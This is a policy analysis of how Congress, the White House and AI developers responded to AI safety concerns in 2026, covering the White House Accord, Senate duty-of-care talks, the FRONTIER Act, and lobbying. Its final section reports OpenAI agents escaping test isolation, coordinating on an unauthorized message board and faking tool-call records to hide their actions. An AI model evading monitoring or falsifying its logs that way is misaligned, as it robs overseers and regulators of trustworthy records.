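|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's special session | Sept. 9 | Members of Congress | "Firewalls" and safety measures | None mentioned |
| Sanders's private briefing | Sept. 9 | Members of both parties and experts | Better-informed members | None specified |
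| Liccardo's letter | Sept. 11 | The House | Votes on safeguards, after debate and amendment | Permission to cooperate with one another on safety |
| Johnson's meeting | Sept. 13 | Members and AI executives | A shared approach, with no text promised | Full participants |

### A special session and a cancelled recess

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI in a post on X the day after Coxon resigned. Mint quotes her as wanting a "massive bipartisan mobilization of government to put the firewalls in effect", along with "necessary safety measures", and as asking members to put party aside. In the passages that Mint and Solender quote, she assigned this work to the government and gave AI developers no role in drafting or advising, though a session could have included hearings with executives. She did not name a bill or say who should write one.

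The president can call Congress into special session, and the leaders of each chamber can summon their members back. Luna therefore needed Trump or her party's leaders to act, but neither supported her. Johnson told CNN on September 13 that if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China.

Two days after Luna's request, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, led a group of House Democrats in making a more specific one. They wrote to Johnson that the House should return at once and stay in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The signers included George Whitesides of California and Lori Trahan, the cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*, a Turkish report based on Axios.

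The signers wrote that several pending bills deserved "consideration, public debate, thoughtful amendment, and action", without choosing among them (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC report). The proposals included bills to require transparency and testing, bills to require a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, and a waiver of antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. Of these, only the waiver would have given developers a part in setting standards, though they would have set them with one another rather than with Congress.

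Johnson refused this request as well. The House then had four working days left before a recess lasting until after the November 3 election, and NEPM reported midweek that most members were about to leave. Liccardo and his cosigners were in the minority, so they could not change the calendar.

Even if members had stayed in Washington, Congress might not have passed a law, because the Senate would have had to pass the same text as the House and Trump opposed new rules. Some Democrats had less reason to hurry because they expected to win one or both chambers. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress". But the letter did force Johnson to say publicly what he would do instead, which was to bring in the companies.

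### Experts without executives

Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on AI risk, writing that Congress was "far behind where we should be". The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) gave the date as September 16 and described it as a briefing with experts. Schumer's forums were also closed to the public, but the first included many chief executives, while Sanders promised his colleagues experts.

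Sanders had already chosen his own remedy before the date of the briefing, which was meant to inform members. On September 3, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced that they would introduce a ban on superintelligence, which they defined at the time as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance or is capable enough to dominate humans. They presented the bill on September 23, a week after the date of the briefing. The bill would also freeze development of the most advanced systems until a new cabinet-level department had hired its staff and written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities.

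Under that plan, the law would require developers to supply information, and the department would write the rules. Casar also wanted the heads of the top AI companies to testify to Congress under oath about safety incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Sworn testimony is the strictest way for Congress to hear from companies, and it addresses the objection Elizabeth Warren made in 2023, when she wanted technology executives to face questions in public.

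Scripps News, citing the Associated Press, reported that current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, even though executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A process that consults only chief executives can miss such disagreements within the companies.

On September 14, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer demanded that the government give all senators a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times. In 2023 he had asked technology leaders to educate the Senate.

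### Johnson's meeting in place of legislation

Johnson described his alternative in two television interviews on September 13. He told NBC that he planned to "summon the platform providers" to one big meeting and "work this out together in the same room". He had raised the idea with Trump, according to The Straits Times, which described it as a plan for Congress to meet with top AI executives.

Of the four proposals, Johnson's came closest to joint drafting. "Work this out together" could mean negotiating the wording of a bill, but it could equally mean agreeing on a voluntary pledge or just exchanging views. Johnson made the remark after noting that the executives had not yet clearly explained how they would pace development, so he may have wanted them to produce a plan for their own conduct at a meeting hosted by Congress.

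His remarks two days later support that reading. He said the leaders of the AI labs "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", NEPM reported. "If they want to slow it down, they should." He did not rule out legislation altogether, since he had told NBC that some guardrails were necessary. But he promised no bill, date or committee, so it was unclear whether he meant the meeting to inform legislation.

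OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. According to Semafor, he said OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation. That offer, too, could cover anything from giving testimony to drafting parts of a bill.

### The argument from China

Johnson refused an emergency session mainly on the grounds that hasty rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, which he called a national security threat. Trump made the same argument to reporters in Ireland, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He also argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies, and he called the idea that AI might destroy the world a "hoax".

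Casar rejected the idea that there was a race to win. He compared it to driving toward a cliff, where the winner is the first to fall off. He also argued that a pause in the United States would slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. A pause would slow them only while they depend on American models, and a long one would give them a strong reason to stop.

Casar wanted to pair the pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty". Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Sanders pointed to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, doubted that China would match American limits. Amodei called for a slowdown but shared part of that worry. He wrote that China could end up dominant if the United States held back, expecting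 China to do the same, and China then cheated.

The China argument is much stronger against a long pause by one country alone than against audits, incident reports or a shutdown switch, which developers could adopt while they continued to train models. Liccardo's group had asked the House to debate such measures, so Johnson's answer was a better argument against Sanders's bill than against the letter he was rejecting.

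Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, criticized Johnson's other argument, that Congress needed time to get the policy right. He told NBC that AI was moving quickly and asked what Republicans had been doing "this entire time".

### Whether the companies could police themselves

The second argument for a meeting instead of a law was that companies could slow down without legislation. Sacks told them to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Coxon partly agreed. On the same NBC program as Johnson, he said he would "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves" while lawmakers developed a longer-term framework. He thought the labs' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. He also warned that a kill switch might soon fail, because a swarm of agents could spread across the internet before anyone used it.

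Coxon saw self-regulation as a stopgap until lawmakers finished a framework, but Johnson had not committed to one.

Self-policing also has a legal problem. A company can slow down alone, but it risks losing customers and investors to rivals that do not. Rivals that agree to slow down together avoid that risk but may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. That makes the antitrust waiver on Liccardo's list important. Johnson's claim that the labs didn't need the government was true of a company acting alone, but it is doubtful when the companies have to act together.

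Critics also questioned the companies' motives. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether firms heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share value. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, thought private companies should not steer the technology alone, especially when their own chief executives were asking for restraint. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders returned to the point on December 2, when he told the Senate that its job was to represent ordinary Americans and "not big tech oligarchs". These concerns apply even if Amodei and Altman are sincere, because both still answer to shareholders and face competitors.

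### The lunch at the White House

Johnson had spoken of a meeting between the industry and Congress, but Trump hosted the September 29 meeting with executives, and Johnson was a guest. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) lists Johnson and several cabinet members among the attendees, with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among the business guests. Musk appeared with Trump and Johnson at the media briefing afterward.

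Trump and the executives signed the agreement now known as the White House Accord, which the White House released as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists steps for companies to take. Johnson summarized these as "robust internal controls" with layers of internal and external review.

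The Accord has no legal force. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. When reporters asked why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Unlike the Accord, a constitution binds people who did not choose to sign it, and courts can enforce it.

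The president's anger may matter more than the legal position suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe Senator Adam Schiff's plan to require approval before a model's release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply without a statute. But such an arrangement can change with the president's mood or with the next president, and it gives Congress and the public little basis for holding anyone accountable.

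Of the meetings proposed or held that month, the lunch came closest to companies and government settling rules together, because both sides signed the same text. Johnson called it a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", which suggests that the companies helped word it but does not show who drafted it. The signers also agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that, it would start from language the companies had already accepted, and a committee that wanted stricter terms would have to argue for departing from it.

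### What senators did the same day

While the executives were at the White House, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. His bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible.

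Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said that he preferred a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He was working on a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. He also argued that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner's shortcut was open to that criticism because it would have skipped committee markup, though the Accord had not gone through a committee either.

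Other senators differed over what the lunch had achieved. Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, wanted mandatory standards. He thought the Senate should take up the issue in the weeks after the election, or return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe. Josh Hawley, who had skipped Schumer's first forum, called for mandatory testing of models before release in a newspaper article published the day of the lunch.

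Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, saw the meeting as the start of a process. He described "convening the industry" to "figure out what sort of self-imposed regs they think they can operate within", perhaps with a certification like those for international quality management standards. He thought this work could also guide state legislatures.

Tillis proposed a larger role for companies in setting the rules than Luna, Liccardo or Sanders did. Companies would first say which limits they could accept, and certification could follow. They would be writing rules for themselves, so this is not quite joint drafting of a statute, but they would set the starting point. A legislator who later wanted a limit that no company had offered would have to show why the industry was wrong about what it could tolerate.

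### From September's meetings to December's bills

Later proposals mostly returned the work to legislators and regulators. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a select committee on AI on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, did the same on September 24. Luján's committee would hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's work on AI and recommend policy. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján did not specify in his letter who would sit on the committee.

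By December 4, members were debating bill text. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. The government would set the safety standards. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three main bills but criticized it because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

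The SAFE draft does leave one thing for companies to write themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a developer to "specify" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and then keep to them. The developer would propose the number for its own models, but it would have to propose one if the Center demanded it. The executives at the September lunch had faced no such demand.

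## How do developers already shape the text of federal AI bills?

Developers can influence a bill's wording without being formally convened, and in 2026 Congress gave them two main chances to do so. In the Senate, three negotiators kept their draft private but took feedback on it from AI companies and advocacy groups. In the House, the sponsors of what became the FRONTIER Act published a draft and invited public comments. Both were consultations, because legislators kept control of the text. Outsiders can compare versions of the House bill only.

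### A Senate draft that the public never saw

The Senate negotiators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were revising an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in November 2023, according to WLRN. On September 10, 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the new version the following week.

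Most of what the public knows about the draft comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters. One source for Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* was "a lobbyist involved in the negotiations", so someone paid to influence the bill was close enough to the drafting to describe it. The report does not name the lobbyist's client, which could have been a developer, a trade group or a critic of the industry.

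The draft centered on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

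Much of the bill's strength would depend on what counts as "reasonable", which Reuters could not find out. If it means doing what other developers do, a company can comply by matching its competitors, however careless they are. If the Commerce Department defines it by regulation, companies get another chance to comment but must follow the final definition. If judges define it case by case, nobody will know the standard until a dispute reaches court. A developer could gain more from one favorable definition than from a large cut in the fines.

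The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government would have. The two most important details are who has to prove their case and whether the model stays off the market during the challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer may then ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order.

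Finally, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

Even the negotiators described the bill differently. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The bill Cruz described might not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

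### How the talks stalled

OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. The skeptics thought the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. This complaint is surprising because the bill included government auditors and a power to block releases. The skeptics may have expected negotiators to weaken those powers, or companies to decide for themselves what was reasonable.

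On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The Senate draft partly met the first two requests, but the negotiators opposed the third.

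Gold had already reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, though it remained the most likely vehicle for action that year. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

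President Trump's opposition to new rules had made a deal less attractive, because senators want a law in return for their concessions and he was hinting that there wouldn't be one. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He proposed a smaller measure, a mandatory kill switch that the companies would control.

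The election then weakened two of the three negotiators. Thune will no longer be majority leader in January, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, had already commented on the draft and will probably have much more say over any bill that replaces it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz told the Associated Press in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. On December 4, AP reported no clear consensus on which ideas would be in a final bill.

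### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. In an opinion article at the time, they called it "the start of a serious national conversation" and listed frontier labs among those they wanted to hear from (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to its limits on state law. The heads of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte, wrote that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

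As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up, and eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to both the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) and the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) incorrectly gives June, probably because of the discussion draft.

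The sponsors changed several important provisions in those seven weeks, and Trahan was working on more changes in November.

| Provision | June 4 draft | July 23 bill | Rewrite reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a "large" developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | No change reported |
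| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Broader reporting duties |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers audit large developers every six months | Yearly audit of large developers; licensed verifiers also assess very large ones at least every six months | New audits of AI systems that help build their successors |
| State laws | Three-year bar on state laws about how developers build models | Bar on new state duties covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal law overrides only weaker state laws |

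The June revenue threshold and audit schedule come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the 15-day deadline comes from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The July bill is tougher on companies than the June draft on incident reporting, and it gives them less relief from state law. In June, Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so developers would have escaped a duty without taking on a federal one in its place. In July, the sponsors limited the bar on state laws to the subjects that the federal bill covers.

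These changes count against the idea that companies simply got what they wanted from the consultation. But the July bill also contains several provisions that suit them:

- Each very large developer picks its own verifier from those that the Commerce Department licenses, as Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the department must check that verifiers are independent of the industry and must revoke the license of one that isn't.
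- The verifier asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore defend a dangerous model by predicting large benefits, and it will usually know more about those than the verifier does.
- An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce is the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers would get a defined procedure and a right to go to court, which they don't have when the White House makes informal demands.
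- Developers may black out trade secrets and details of their safeguards in the reports they publish, although they must explain why and give the government access to the full version.

In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed verifiers also get immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Few firms would want the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its license as the main one.

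Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined bill in December. LegiScan lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to two committees in July. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce her version again in any case.

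### Tracing one clause

The definition of a large developer is a good clause to trace because Anthropic published a proposal on it before either House text existed. In July 2025, the company suggested a federal transparency law that would cover only the largest developers, using a cutoff such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

Obernolte and Trahan did not follow this in June. Their draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, California's frontier safety law. Hendrix notes that lawyers at DLA Piper thought these parts of the draft drew on state laws. In July the sponsors added a $1 billion spending test.

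The bill moved towards Anthropic's proposal without copying it. A young company that has earned $60 million over three years and spent $500 million a year on AI development would be a large developer under the July bill, but not under the June draft or Anthropic's examples. A company that earns $400 million a year and spends little on AI would meet Anthropic's revenue test but not the July definition, which requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic would count as a large developer under all three, so the change did not relieve it of any duties. Anthropic might have gained if the new test covered a smaller rival.

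This comparison shows that a company made a related suggestion before the text came to resemble it in one respect, but not that the suggestion caused the change. A billion dollars is an obvious round number, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, explained the spending test differently, as a way to spare startups. Staff may never have read Anthropic's proposal, or Anthropic may have repeated it in private comments.

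The incident-reporting deadline likely has a different source: the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025. The July bill starts the 72 hours when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The RAISE Act has the same deadline and almost the same wording. Such distinctive wording is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared round number. The sponsors may also have wanted a shorter deadline after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited that incident when she announced the bill.

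Comparing texts is even less useful for finding what a company persuaded legislators to leave out. The June draft had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, and the FRONTIER Act has none. A developer might have asked for the cut, or the sponsors might have moved the section to another bill when they split the package. To find out, an outsider would need the comments companies sent and the versions staff wrote in between, and Congress has no duty to publish either.

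### Where the companies stand

In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI proposed that developers work with the government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. Google asked for national rules on frontier models in place of state ones. By September 2026, OpenAI supported Senate talks on a binding duty of care. It still stood to gain, because the Senate draft would also have overridden some state laws.

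Anthropic has generally been more willing to accept state rules. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before California's governor signed it. Consistent with that record, it was skeptical of the Senate talks a year later and sided with groups that wanted stricter terms. Its position may reflect sincere concern about safety, and it may also help Anthropic commercially, since the company markets itself as the careful developer and already does much of what these laws require.

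Meta and Nvidia have given fewer signs of what binding rules they would accept. Their chief executives signed the White House Accord, but it is voluntary. Elizabeth Warren says Nvidia's Jensen Huang claims the government should not impose "meaningful regulations" on his business, but she is one of his harshest critics. Nvidia also has different priorities from the others because it mainly sells chips, so export controls affect it far more than incident reporting does.

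According to Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party auditing. He told Saxena that Congress could move quickly where they agree. The two groups could still disagree about who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying, which bills or issues they lobbied on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. They do not have to disclose which side they took or what wording they proposed. A filing can show that a developer lobbied on H.R. 9925, but not whether it wanted the bill's 72-hour deadline kept, lengthened or removed.

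Spending is a rough measure of lobbying effort. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. People in the industry have committed far more to elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In September 2025, Meta set up its own committee to support candidates in state elections.

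In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Public First Action was therefore spending against the group backed by the president of another leading developer while legislators were writing the bills.

Campaign spending affects a bill's text less directly than a lobbyist's suggested amendment does. It can help decide who gets elected to Congress, and a member who fears an expensive campaign against her may drop a clause without being asked. But in 2026 voters also gave members a reason to go against wealthy donors. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

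Personal access can matter more than either kind of spending. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president. When Democrats won the midterms, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists. The chip decision concerned trade and needed no vote in Congress, so it doesn't show how much a company could influence a safety bill.

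### Why preemption is the main bargaining point

Most clauses in a safety bill impose burdens on developers, and preemption of state laws is the main thing Congress can offer them in return. Large developers already face frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal law with preemption would replace several sets of duties with one instead of adding another. Companies can therefore have reason to support a federal law even if it is fairly demanding.

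Congress has struggled to preempt state AI laws without offering something in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws that the department considered onerous, which drew threats of lawsuits. These setbacks gave supporters of preemption good reason to offer safety rules in exchange.

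The exchange has opponents in both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler opposed preemption even as part of a serious safety bill, and ARI president Brad Carson argued that states had protected families while Congress stalled. Houchin defended preemption, warning that the country could fall behind China under "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

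State laws also give Congress a reason to act. Nat Purser, from a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that aggressive state legislation was one reason she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Every strict state law makes a single federal standard more valuable to developers, so states give bargaining power to the federal legislators who might later override their laws.

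How much the companies gain depends on the type of preemption. The July bill would bar states from setting stricter rules on the subjects it covers. Trahan's rewrite would allow stricter state rules, so developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules and would get little relief. In his statements for the July bill, Obernolte stressed clear rules for developers, and his office presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's purposes. That goal may explain why he has not signed on to the rewrite, though he could also object to its new audit duties.

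Even small differences in wording can change what developers get. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the July bill would bar states from imposing "new" obligations, but the summary also lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws among the clause's targets. A developer would want the sponsors to settle whether those laws survive, because resolving the question in court could take years.

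Two California bills show why a company might support state legislation and still want preemption. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies under state supervision certify AI models, and given developers who volunteered for certification some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 put its main duties on AI auditors, who would have had to enroll with the state and follow rules on their conduct. Neither bill would have burdened developers much, so supporting them would not show that a company accepts the kind of state law that the FRONTIER Act was meant to override, such as one requiring developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

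Democrats could write a floor into their bill next year without asking the companies, but they will still need some Republican votes to pass it in the Senate. Republicans such as Cruz and Obernolte have treated relief from state laws as part of any deal, and developers that want this relief can press for it through those Republicans.

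## What do lawmakers need from developers that they cannot learn elsewhere?

The best defense of developers' influence over these bills is that lawmakers can't write good rules without their help. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Good safety rules depend on facts about unreleased models, test results, incidents and costs.
2. Developers hold those facts, and outsiders mostly don't.
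3. Developers disclose more when they take part in making the rules.
4. Rules that developers helped to shape are easier to carry out.

Even if all of this is true, lawmakers may only need to question developers and show them drafts. The case for letting companies write the text also depends on their having knowledge that they can't pass on by answering questions or commenting.

### What only the developers know

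Many clauses in the current bills rest on guesses about what happens inside a few companies. To set a reporting deadline, a legislator needs to know how quickly companies notice that something has gone wrong. Mark Warner wants the government to have each new model for at least 45 days before release, so he needs to know what evaluators could test in that time and what the delay would cost. The facts that developers have and others usually lack are of four kinds:

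- What unreleased models can do. Developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside can try them.
- How the company tested a model, including the results it did not publish and how closely staff watched the tests.
- Incidents and near misses, along with the logs of what the model did.
- What a precaution costs in staff, computing and lost time.

Well before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Outsiders learned of this exchange only months later, in 2026. Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar repeated this account from The New York Times in a letter of October 29, which Constantin (2026) covers in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

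In August, Casar and 28 colleagues had asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during testing, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They sent 23 questions, due August 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI replied on August 31 but, the lawmakers say, left out the warnings. The omission matters for drafting because a legal duty to monitor tests may look excessive if the breach was a freak accident, but much more reasonable if employees had asked for better monitoring and executives had put the schedule first.

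Developers don't always know the facts either. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agent was responsible. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September letter in which ten House members from both parties noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the hack for roughly a week. Anthropic took months to detect three similar incidents of its own. A committee that wanted to know about such attacks would have done well to ask the victims too.

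Models may also become harder for their developers to understand. Nat Purser, the audit advocate who sees room for a deal in the next Congress, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why [the models are] doing what they're doing". Developers will still know more than Congress, but on some questions even they won't know enough.

A company also has reasons to give misleading answers, since it gains if its models look safe and precautions look expensive. Lawmakers can ask an independent evaluator to check a claim about safety, but the company's rivals are almost the only other source on the cost of complying with a rule. If one developer says a test takes two months and another says it takes a week, staff learn that the estimate is in doubt. They are less likely to learn this if the companies agree on an answer first, which is a reason to question the companies separately before bringing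 them together.

### Other routes to the same facts

Congress has several other sources. They differ a lot in what they can see, and most of them need somebody's cooperation.

| Source | What it can show lawmakers | What its access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | What an executive will say in public, sometimes under oath | An invitation from the committee, and a willing witness |
| Subpoena | Testimony and existing documents | A committee majority or its chair, and enforcement if the company refuses |
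| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test results, including some for unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers, and the Commerce Department's willingness to share |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress | What federal agencies know and how well they do their work | A legal right to agency records, but no general right to a private company's |
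| Independent evaluators | Test results and investigations of incidents | The developer's permission |
| Academics | How released models behave | Public access, which goes deepest for models that anyone can download |
| Whistleblowers | Internal warnings and incidents that the company has not announced | Employees who will risk their jobs |

Redwood Research and METR, two independent nonprofits that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, produced the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face breach after reviewing the AI agents' activity. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. The agents also looked for ways to alter or hide records of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts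 that the reviewers examined, an agent had successfully faked a "tool call", the record of a step such as running a program. The reviewers considered this small-scale, but faked records could mislead regulators who rely on developers' logs.

METR and Redwood could do this work only because OpenAI gave them access. When 23 House members wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on August 10, the company had "yet to release the relevant logs" from its own incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. The ten members who wrote in September, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concluded that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting".

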